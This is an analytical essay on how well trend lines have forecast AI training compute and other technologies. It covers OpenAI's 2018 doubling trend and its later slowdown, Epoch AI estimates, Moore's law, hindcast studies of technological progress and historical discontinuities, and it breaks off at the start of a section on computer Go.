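| May 2020 | 9.1 | 1.0 million | 280 |
| April 2021 | 12.4 | 9.7 million | 2,700 |

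As with Lohn and Musser's line, the difference comes from the starting level. A line that doubles every 3.4 months and reaches 100 times GPT-3's compute in April 2021 passes through 70 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, far below AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov probably read his figure off the line on OpenAI's chart, which runs through the middle of fifteen systems and therefore well below the largest. For a forecast like Brockman's, which is about the largest runs, 2,700 is the relevant figure.

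Lyzhov's result also depended on his estimating every possible record correctly, and readers disputed his estimate for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation assumed that 600 versions of the program each trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's chips, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 28,000 petaflop/s-days. As a commenter noted, this would have kept the trend roughly on track. The trend line from AlphaGo Zero reaches about 40,000 petaflop/s-days in January 2019, when DeepMind announced AlphaStar.

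Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered all 600 versions together, because new versions branched off from old ones that had stopped learning. He estimated 2 × 10^23 operations using figures from DeepMind's later paper. Another commenter pointed out that he had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, and whether the trend ended in 2017 or 2019 depends on which one is used. It could not have lasted much longer than that, because by April 2021 the trend line was 350 times higher than even the highest estimate for AlphaStar.

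### One trend or two

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, had far more data. They collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, choosing systems with many citations, record results, historical importance or notable use. For systems from 2020 onward they relied on their own judgment, because citations take time to accumulate. They then divided the recent systems into "regular-scale" and "large-scale" and fitted lines to the periods before and after AlphaZero, the last system on OpenAI's chart. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals and the number of systems:

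| Systems | AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2), 31 systems | 4.5 (3.3–7.1), 62 systems | 5.7 (4.9–6.8), 93 systems |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8), 24 systems | 4.2 (3.1–6.0), 47 systems | 5.7 (5.0–6.8), 72 systems |
| Large-scale, from late 2015 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), 7 systems | 8.7 (5.4–14.6), 15 systems | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), 19 systems |

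Over the period OpenAI studied, a dataset with twice as many systems gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the published 3.4. So Amodei and Hernandez's description of 2012 to 2017 was about right, and the mistake was to extend the trend beyond those years.

In the top row, compute grew more slowly over the whole period (doubling every 5.7 months) than in either half (every 3.7 and 4.5 months), because the fitted level dropped between the halves. The first line ends at about 10^21 operations in December 2017, and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A few game-playing programs that used enormous amounts of compute had pulled up the end of the first line, while most of the later systems used ordinary amounts.

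Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or a separate group of models trained with much more compute emerged in late 2015, and OpenAI's trend line combined the two groups. They prefer the second interpretation because it fits the data after 2017 better and because they think the large models reflect a sharp change in funding.

The top row gives little support to the one-trend interpretation, since the intervals for the doubling times of 3.7 and 4.5 months overlap almost completely. With two trends, there is still a slowdown among the largest models. Their doubling time went from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and those intervals don't overlap. Compute for ordinary research kept growing at about the same pace.

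Sevilla and colleagues describe the second trend as post-hoc. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a threshold that would select them automatically. The threshold was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems published at around the same time. Lower thresholds raised the number of large models from 20 to 32 but only changed the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. This doesn't show that there are two kinds of model, because a line through the upper part of any cloud of points will have some slope. A better test would sort the models by something other than compute, such as their budgets or whether anyone expected to make money from them. The paper's rough cost figures don't help much, since they fall from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero to $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Sevilla and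 colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

The large-scale trend, which replaced OpenAI's much too steep line, proved too shallow when tested on models released after February 2022, which were not used to fit it. Its headline version, fitted to data from September 2015 onward, doubles every 9.9 months and ends at 8 × 10^23 operations. Extended to March 2023, it predicts 2 × 10^24, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used ten times as much. By July 2025, the line is 35 times below the largest known training run. Even with the fastest doubling time in the 95% interval, 7.7 months, the prediction is 16 times too low.

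Epoch AI, which treats the 2022 paper as its own earlier work, stopped using the large-scale category in 2024. It defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Applying this rule doesn't require judgment by eye, and single outliers affect the results less. Data up to May 2024 give strong evidence that growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. For notable models of every size, a single exponential of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 fits about as well as any curve with a break. People who disagree about whether the compute trend broke may therefore be looking at different sets of models.

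### Two Go programs

Several of these results depend on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a slightly earlier Go program from the same year. Sevilla and colleagues show how much in a separate analysis of record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than every system before them. They warn against fitting lines to records, since outliers dominate them. For 2016 to 2022 they found:

| Record-setting models | Number | Doubling time | Share of variation explained (R²) |
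|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

Removing two models increases the number of records, because several later models were smaller than AlphaGo Zero but larger than everything else. With the two models included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of one year, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table is probably right, because the paper's fitted line rises 250-fold in six years, which is about eight doublings, or one every nine months.

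Without the two programs, records doubled at nearly the same rate before 2016 (every 7.2 months) as afterwards (every 7.5 months). There is still a sudden jump around September 2015, when DeepMind's first AlphaGo appeared. The earlier line ends at 3 × 10^18 operations and the later one starts at 10^21, about 8.4 doublings higher. Steady doubling every 7.3 months would have added another 8.4 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so the jump and the steady growth together account for almost 17 of the 18 doublings that OpenAI measured. On this account, about half of the growth that OpenAI's line showed as a steady trend came from a single jump. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the line before 2016 is based on seven models and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months.

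Epoch AI also leaves the two programs out of its preferred estimate, arguing that they are unusual because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating how fast compute for ordinary training runs is growing. But it doesn't justify the 2018 forecasts, since OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero in its headline and Brockman told Congress that the doubling would continue.

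Treating AlphaGo Zero as an outlier also can't explain the whole slowdown. Compute grew 46-fold from the translation system of September 2016 to GPT-3, doubling every eight months. It had doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to the translation system. Growth therefore slowed to less than half its earlier pace even without AlphaGo Zero, which made the slowdown look like a complete stop. OpenAI's chart put the translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days. That estimate is uncertain, but the possible range of 25 to 250 only changes the later doubling time to between 6 and 11 months.

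### Growth since 2020

The record started to rise quickly again after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In September 2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A slightly later article in the Italian magazine Internazionale, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27, which would be about twice as large.

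How fast the record has grown depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Yearly growth to Grok 4 (July 2025) | Yearly growth to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 5.0-fold | 4.6-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.0-fold | 3.1-fold |

Starting from AlphaGo Zero gives the slowest growth because it used far more compute than other systems of its time. Starting from GPT-3 leaves out the two and a half years in which the record barely rose. All of these rates are far below the 11.5-fold annual growth of 2012 to 2017. If that growth had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used 2.8 × 10^31 operations, about 55,000 times as many as Grok 4.

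The growth rate also depends on which systems are counted. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 operations according to Internazionale, so training compute for OpenAI's GPT models grew about 17,000-fold in the two years to GPT-3. That is a doubling about every seven weeks, during the same years when Lyzhov found that the record for training compute had stalled. Epoch AI interprets this as language models catching up. They started with far less compute than the largest game-playing systems, reached the frontier around mid-2020, and then slowed to the frontier's own pace of about 5-fold a year.

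Epoch AI tested its estimate of 4-fold annual growth by projecting forward from GPT-3. This gave 1 × 10^25 operations for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023, close to its estimates for the models released in those months, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. But both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rate, so this was partly a test of fit. Epoch AI therefore also calculated rates from models published by June 2020 and found annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. These rates give between 0.8 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 for GPT-4. That range includes Epoch AI's estimate, but it is wide, and a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose a value within it. OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold a year, restarted from GPT-3, gives 28 × 10^25, which is 14 times too high.

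The best model is also no longer always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. Then they found ways to improve reasoning through post-training, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because competitors were ahead in coding and it lacked the time to run the experiments and gather the data needed to scale them up. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training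 runs kept growing.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, in which compute grew about 100-fold each time. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the estimate of almost 10^27 for Astra is right, the prediction came true, and OpenAI reached the level expected of GPT-5 about a year late. OpenAI's measurements suggest a similar pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, after pre-training, OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 predicted text about equally well, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and that later models began to improve again.

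All recent compute figures are much less certain than those of 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez could confirm most of their estimates with the developers. Companies now seldom publish enough detail. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on remarks about its cost, and labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The definition of training compute is also getting harder to apply, because if a large model writes the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count toward the small one's total. Taken literally, Astra's figure implies growth of only 1.8-fold a year since Grok 4, but these uncertainties make it weak evidence that growth has slowed again.

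### Why growth slowed

Hernandez, who had helped draw the original line, said in an August 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How quickly is AI advancing?*, that he thought the slowdown came mainly from slower growth in spending on the largest models. He put that growth at between 2-fold and 4-fold a year, down from perhaps 8-fold, but said it was hard to estimate because much of the information is private.

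His figures are consistent with each other. He attributed about 40,000-fold of the growth between 2012 and 2018 to spending and 8-fold to Moore's Law, which multiply to 320,000-fold, close to OpenAI's headline figure. Growth of 40,000-fold over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 8-fold a year. If hardware efficiency keeps doubling every two years, spending growth of 2-fold to 4-fold a year gives compute growth of 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold a year, and nearly all the later estimates fall in that range. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This agrees with the lower part of Hernandez's range, though a single rate since 2016 can't show when the change happened.

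Spending growth slowed too early for the expense of training runs to explain it. When growth stalled, the largest run had cost between $10 million and $35 million, while Carey put the limit for a private company at $20 billion. Several companies could have afforded a run ten times larger in 2019 but chose not to do one. Budgets later rose far above the level at which growth had stalled, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million.

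Cost explains why training compute never returned to the growth rate of the 2018 trend. At Grok 4's price per operation, a training run on that trend line would have cost about $27 trillion in July 2025, nearly a year of US economic output.

A lack of commercial purpose fits the dates better. A comment on Lyzhov's post argued that research money is finite and that a bigger model has to do something its owner needs. AlphaGo Zero brought DeepMind publicity but had no obvious customers. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and in 2023 Hernandez thought there was enough commercial excitement to keep spending growing for at least a few years. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because nobody seems to have measured how much developers in 2018 or 2019 expected to earn from larger training runs.

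Technical limits probably mattered too. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a very large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers have to split its layers among chips that constantly exchange results. Teams needed years to learn to do this efficiently. Epoch AI suggests that runs above roughly 10^22 operations required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. AlphaGo Zero had already used sixteen times that much in 2017, but Google already had the chips, and thousands of chips can play separate games of Go without exchanging much data. AlphaGo Zero may therefore have been an outlier partly because it avoided the communication limits that language models faced.

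Before that limit, growth had been unusually easy. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez explained that compute rose quickly after 2012 because cloud data centres and gaming computers already contained many suitable chips, which researchers could switch to AI much faster than universities could train new researchers. Epoch AI calls this a "compute overhang" and tentatively suggests that it explains the break. In its account, developers had been using far less compute than was available, caught up in a few years, and then had to build new clusters to keep growing.

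The overhang explains more of the record than the alternatives do. It accounts for the very fast growth up to 2017, the slowdown when training still cost far less than companies could afford, and the steady growth once they were building clusters. A hard technical limit or a lack of money would explain the slowdown but not the later growth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also finds that larger clusters have probably been the main source of growth since 2018, as one would expect if idle chips had run out.

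Sevilla and colleagues list two further causes. The first is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. They report that graphics processors sold for up to three times the list price in Germany and Austria in 2021. But the shortage began more than two years after AlphaGo Zero, so at most it prolonged the stall. The second is that companies may have trained larger models in secret. This is hard to rule out for any one year, but secret runs would have had to be hundreds of times larger than GPT-3 to continue the trend until 2020.

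### Which warnings were right

Brockman's five-year forecast implied a training run of about 2 × 10^28 operations by mid-2023. The largest run Epoch AI knew of at that point, GPT-4, used 2 × 10^25, one-thousandth of that amount. The weaker claim in his written testimony was more accurate, though the size of the largest known run hardly grew in the first two years.

Carey was right that the trend could not continue for five more years, as the forecast required, and his assumptions hold up well. Between GPT-3 ($4.6 million) and Grok 4 ($500 million), spending grew 2.5-fold a year and compute grew 4.2-fold, so the compute bought by each dollar grew about 1.7-fold a year. Carey had assumed between 1.2 and 1.8, though the agreement is only rough because the two cost estimates use different methods. But the trend stopped almost as soon as he wrote, when training runs still cost about a thousandth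 of his ceiling for private spending, so something other than that ceiling ended it.

Garfinkel correctly expected the growth of compute to slow fairly soon. He also claimed that AI progress would slow as a result. Whether he was right about that depends on how much each increase in compute improves AI systems.

OpenAI's analysis contained the most accurate warning. It attributed the growth to using more chips at once and spending more money on them, which is close to the best explanation of the slowdown now available. Amodei and Hernandez drew a weaker conclusion from this than they could have, because they expected further techniques and cheaper chips to arrive in time. In May 2020, Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to extend a line and have some idea of what would stop it. The compute trend had ended more than two years earlier. The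 introduction to the interview still gave 300,000-fold as the increase from 2012 to "today". That figure dated from 2017, and it was off by only a factor of two because growth had stalled.

The same reasoning applies to the current growth of about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018 and expects that this could end after 2027. Growth would then fall to 2.9-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run now uses 5% of the world's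 AI chips and runs stop getting longer, 5-fold growth would require all of the chips in about seven years with capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, or in a little over four years with capacity growing 2.5-fold. Like Carey's ceilings, these figures are upper bounds on how long the trend could last.

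## How well trend lines have predicted other technologies

People remember the 2018 compute trend because it failed and Moore's law because it held, so neither case shows how often trend lines work. Moore's law does have the advantage that Gordon Moore published a dated, numerical forecast and revised it ten years later.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964. His measure was the number of components on a chip at which each component is cheapest to make. Smaller chips waste packaging, and larger ones too often contain a defect. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put this number at 50 and rising by about a factor of two a year. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason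 why it shouldn't stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. (Ten doublings from 50 actually give 51,200.)

The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in those ten years, or roughly 500-fold growth, so the forecast was too high by about a factor of two.

The 1975 revision is more instructive because Moore examined the causes of growth rather than simply fitting a new line. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed in 32 times as many components. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the surface. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines for years to come, but the newest memory chips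 had almost no wasted surface left, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since the other two factors alone amount to 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months.

The two-year doubling is the version of Moore's law that people now quote, and it lasted for decades. But it describes the number of transistors, and buyers of computers mostly wanted speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on computing hardware, reproduces a chart showing that processor speed kept up with Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind. Chip makers could still add transistors, but they had to use them for several parallel processing cores, which help only if programmers can split up the task. In 2005, extending the transistor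 line would have given a correct forecast, but doing the same for speed would not, even though the two lines had looked much the same for 25 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* concludes that Moore's law is useful within an era of chip design but not across eras.

Moore's law is also an unusual test of forecasting because the forecast influenced the outcome. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers across the semiconductor industry treated it as a schedule they had to meet. Nobody treated the 3.4-month doubling of training compute that way.

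### Hindcasts on dozens of technologies

Testing how well trend lines predict in general requires many technologies that weren't chosen for their fame. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included every series they could find that met basic requirements, such as having no missing years. They then ran hindcasts from each past year of each series and recorded the errors on a logarithmic scale.

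Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas. Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, did best. Under it, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. They did about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially, and in that case the two laws make the same forecast. A formula that combined both laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

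Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and products that changed slowly, such as beer, sodium and refined sugar, were among the easiest to forecast. Typical errors were substantial. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

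A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight advantage. It also found that the two laws' forecasts are nearly always wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how large the errors in a trend forecast should be. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes.

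Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

After an unusually good year, a technology that follows an ordinary trend line returns to the line the next year, whereas in a random walk with drift the gain is permanent and later growth starts from the new level. A forecaster who assumes a random walk therefore starts from the latest data point, estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes, and adds that amount for each year ahead.

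Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*, which Farmer and Lafond call the volatility.

- New shocks arrive in each of the *t* years ahead. Variances of independent shocks add up, so they contribute *tK*² to the expected squared error.
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, because it is an average of only *m* noisy changes. Its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the mistake every year, so the error after *t* years is *t* times as large and the squared error *t*² times as large, which contributes *t*²*K*²/*m*.

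Together they give *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). Since the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same few changes, Farmer and Lafond divide the error by the estimated *K* and get

expected squared error, in units of *K*² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

With five past changes, the first factor is 2, and the expected squared error is 9.6 after three years and 60 after ten. With fifteen past changes, it is 19 after ten years. The two sources of error are equal when *t* = *m*, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the expected error comes from misjudging the slope.

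The hindcast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond traced this to correlated shocks, where a good year tends to follow a good year, and a version of the model that included them matched the data well at nearly every horizon. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias, but beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Several of the technologies had clear breaks in their trends. The errors include the effect of those breaks, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

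Farmer and Lafond's results probably make trend lines look more reliable than they are, because they decided which technologies had improved by looking at the whole record, including the years they then forecast. Forecasters at the time could not have done this. It made technologies that improved for a while and then got worse more likely to be excluded. The 13 they excluded included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of about 14% a year. Still, experts did no better on nuclear power. For decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

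The formula also gives a benchmark for Moore's 1965 forecast. In 38 years of transistor cost data, the volatility is 0.24 in natural logarithms, or 0.35 doublings. With that volatility, a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes should typically miss by about 1.9 doublings (0.35 × √30). Moore missed by one doubling. He forecast component counts rather than costs, and he could not have known the volatility, but the comparison suggests that he did well, with some luck and help from an unusually smooth trend.

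### The 2018 trend with a prediction interval

Amodei and Hernandez gave no prediction interval for training compute. The same method can supply one from their published estimates, taking the largest system on their chart as of each October:

| October | Largest system so far | Petaflop/s-days | Doublings in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.0058 | – |
| 2013 | AlexNet | 0.0058 | 0 |
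| 2014 | VGG | 0.12 | 4.4 |
| 2015 | VGG | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2016 | Translation system | 79 | 9.4 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | 4.6 |

The average is 3.7 doublings a year, again close to one every 3.4 months. The standard deviation is 3.9 doublings, which is larger than the average and eleven times the volatility of transistor costs. This table omits Deep Speech 2, from December 2015, because the translation system overtook it before the following October. The volatility is 4.1 when every record, including Deep Speech 2, is used at its actual date.

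From AlphaGo Zero, the forecast for October 2020 is 11 doublings. The record by then was GPT-3, slightly less than one doubling above AlphaGo Zero. Whether a prediction interval includes that outcome depends on where the volatility comes from. The chart's own volatility is one option. Another is to borrow it from other technologies, because Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also more volatile. They fitted this relation with a straight line and with a curve (a power law), and the two give very different answers for a trend this fast:

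| Source of the volatility | Volatility (doublings) | 80% interval for October 2020 (doublings) | 90% interval (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart | 3.9 | −2.1 to 24.0 | −7.2 to 29.2 |
| Other technologies, straight-line fit | 2.8 | 3.1 to 18.9 | 0.9 to 21.1 |
| Other technologies, power-law fit | 1.4 | 7.0 to 15.0 | 5.8 to 16.1 |

The intervals in the first row use the wider Student *t* distribution because the volatility there is estimated from only five changes. The intervals in the other rows are calculated as if the volatility were known. Allowing for correlated shocks would widen every interval by about a quarter, but the outcome in the last row would still fall outside both intervals.

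The first row is the most reliable, because it follows the procedure that Farmer and Lafond tested. The other two rows extend a fitted relation far beyond its data, since the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved at a third of the speed of the compute trend. An interval that reflected the uncertainty would have included the outcome, but only because it was wide enough to include almost anything. Its upper end is 17 million-fold growth in three years. Over the five years of Brockman's forecast to Congress, the 80% interval would have run from no growth to about 150 billion-fold growth. Anybody who had calculated the interval in 2018 would have seen that the data were compatible both with the trend continuing and with it having just stopped.

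The model fits this series poorly. A record cannot fall, so the negative ends of the intervals are impossible and the shocks cannot follow a normal distribution. More seriously, the method forecasts from the latest point and assumes all the progress it shows is permanent. That is reasonable for the price of a chemical, because this year's factory will still be there next year. But if AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, the assumption is a bad one and an ordinary trend line would have been the better model.

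The estimated drift also depends only on the first and last points, since the values in between cancel out. A startlingly high last point therefore raises both the forecast's starting level and its slope. Farmer and Lafond's technologies have complete yearly records that nobody collected in response to a startling year, and their formula doesn't correct for a hand-picked series.

### Sudden jumps

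Hindcasts measure typical errors, but a technology might also suddenly leave its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for historical cases of this in 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if it judged, subjectively, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to plainly depart from it.

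| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. The first nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

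These counts overstate how often trends jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions from social media, a bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). Even in this sample, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

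Some jumps were predictable from a different trend line. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range, but they could not speed up Atlantic crossings until one could fly the whole way. When that happened in 1919, the record speed for a crossing rose about fourfold at once. Grace thinks someone following rockets could have foreseen the similar jump that the first intercontinental missiles caused.

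The study is less useful for judging a slowdown, since it counted only progress that was faster than the trend predicted. Its measure also makes jumps hard to find in a trend that is already steep. Between December 2015 and September 2016, the compute record rose by 8 doublings, or more than 250-fold. At the pace since AlexNet, that would have taken 4.6 years. It took nine months, so by the study's measure it was a jump of less than four years, too small to count.

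Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Usually the new rate was faster, but some records went unbeaten for a long time. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and on many measures remained the largest for forty years. The first pyramids reached 146 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

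AlphaGo Zero looks more like these cases than like transistors. Trends in the size of objects averaged more than five jumps each, compared with about two for all trends. This may be because one determined builder with enough money can set a record that nobody else has reason to match. The compute used in the largest training run is the same kind of record. Trends in performance were smoother. For example, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

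### The age of a trend

Hernandez relied on age when he talked to Clearer Thinking in 2023. He called it "a safe bet" that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates for perhaps ten or twenty years, because they had been doing so for a long time, but he made an exception for spending on training runs. This is the reasoning behind Lindy's Law, under which a trend of age *a* has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. The cases so far allow a rough test:

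| Trend | Age at the time | Chance of lasting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly doubling of chip components, 1965 | 6 years | 38% for ten more years | Nearly lasted, with nine doublings |
| The same trend, 1975 | 16 years | 76% for five more years | Slowed, as Moore expected |
| Processor speed, 2005 | 26 years | 72% for ten more years | Fell behind at once |
| Training compute, May 2018 | 5.7 years | 53% for five more years | Had already stopped |

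Under the rule, two or three of the four trends should have survived. Only one did, and it had the worst odds. If the four cases were independent, a result this poor would happen by chance about one time in six even if the rule were correct. The test is also unfair to the rule, because nobody would pick 2005 as the date for processor speed if the trend had not ended then. The table does show that Moore beat the rule in 1975 because he knew which cause of growth was running out.

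Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts offer better evidence that a long record helps. Forecasts based on more past years were more accurate, up to 16 years, the longest window Farmer and Lafond report in detail. But the improvement was about what one would expect if each technology had a constant drift and a longer record only made the estimate of that drift more accurate. This is a reason to trust the slope of an old trend, but it doesn't show that old trends are less likely to break.

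The ages of these trends support only part of what Hernandez said. The hardware trend was nearly 60 years old in 2023, so under the rule it had an 85% chance of lasting ten more years and a 74% chance of lasting twenty. His measurements of algorithmic efficiency started with AlexNet in 2012, so that trend was about 11 years old, with a 52% chance of lasting ten more years and a 35% chance of lasting twenty. Rapid growth in spending also began around 2012, so age alone cannot explain why he was more confident in algorithms than in spending.

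His actual reason was a limit on spending. He put the most expensive training runs at $20 million to $100 million and pointed out that, at the current rate of growth, they would soon cost tens of billions. But in the same interview he described a limit on progress in algorithms too, though it is harder to predict when that limit will be reached. He said this progress probably depends on exponentially growing investment from scientists and engineers, and will end when there are no more very talented people to recruit.

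## Computer Go: a trend drawn before AlphaGo and a dispute about hindsight

Programs that play the board game Go improved fairly steadily for about thirty years, and individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of them. Then DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to the problem and used far more computing power, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Katja Grace had published the trend in 2013, which makes this an unusual case of a trend line drawn before the event.

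### Stones and Elo points

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap in strength between the players. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and each step is worth roughly one stone. Professionals have nine dan grades of their own, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts a professional grade as a third of a stone and places the top professional grade at 9 dan on the amateur scale.

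The Elo system instead rates players by their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of games, and one rated 230 points above should win 79%. DeepMind treated one stone as worth about 230 Elo points.

### The line from 2013

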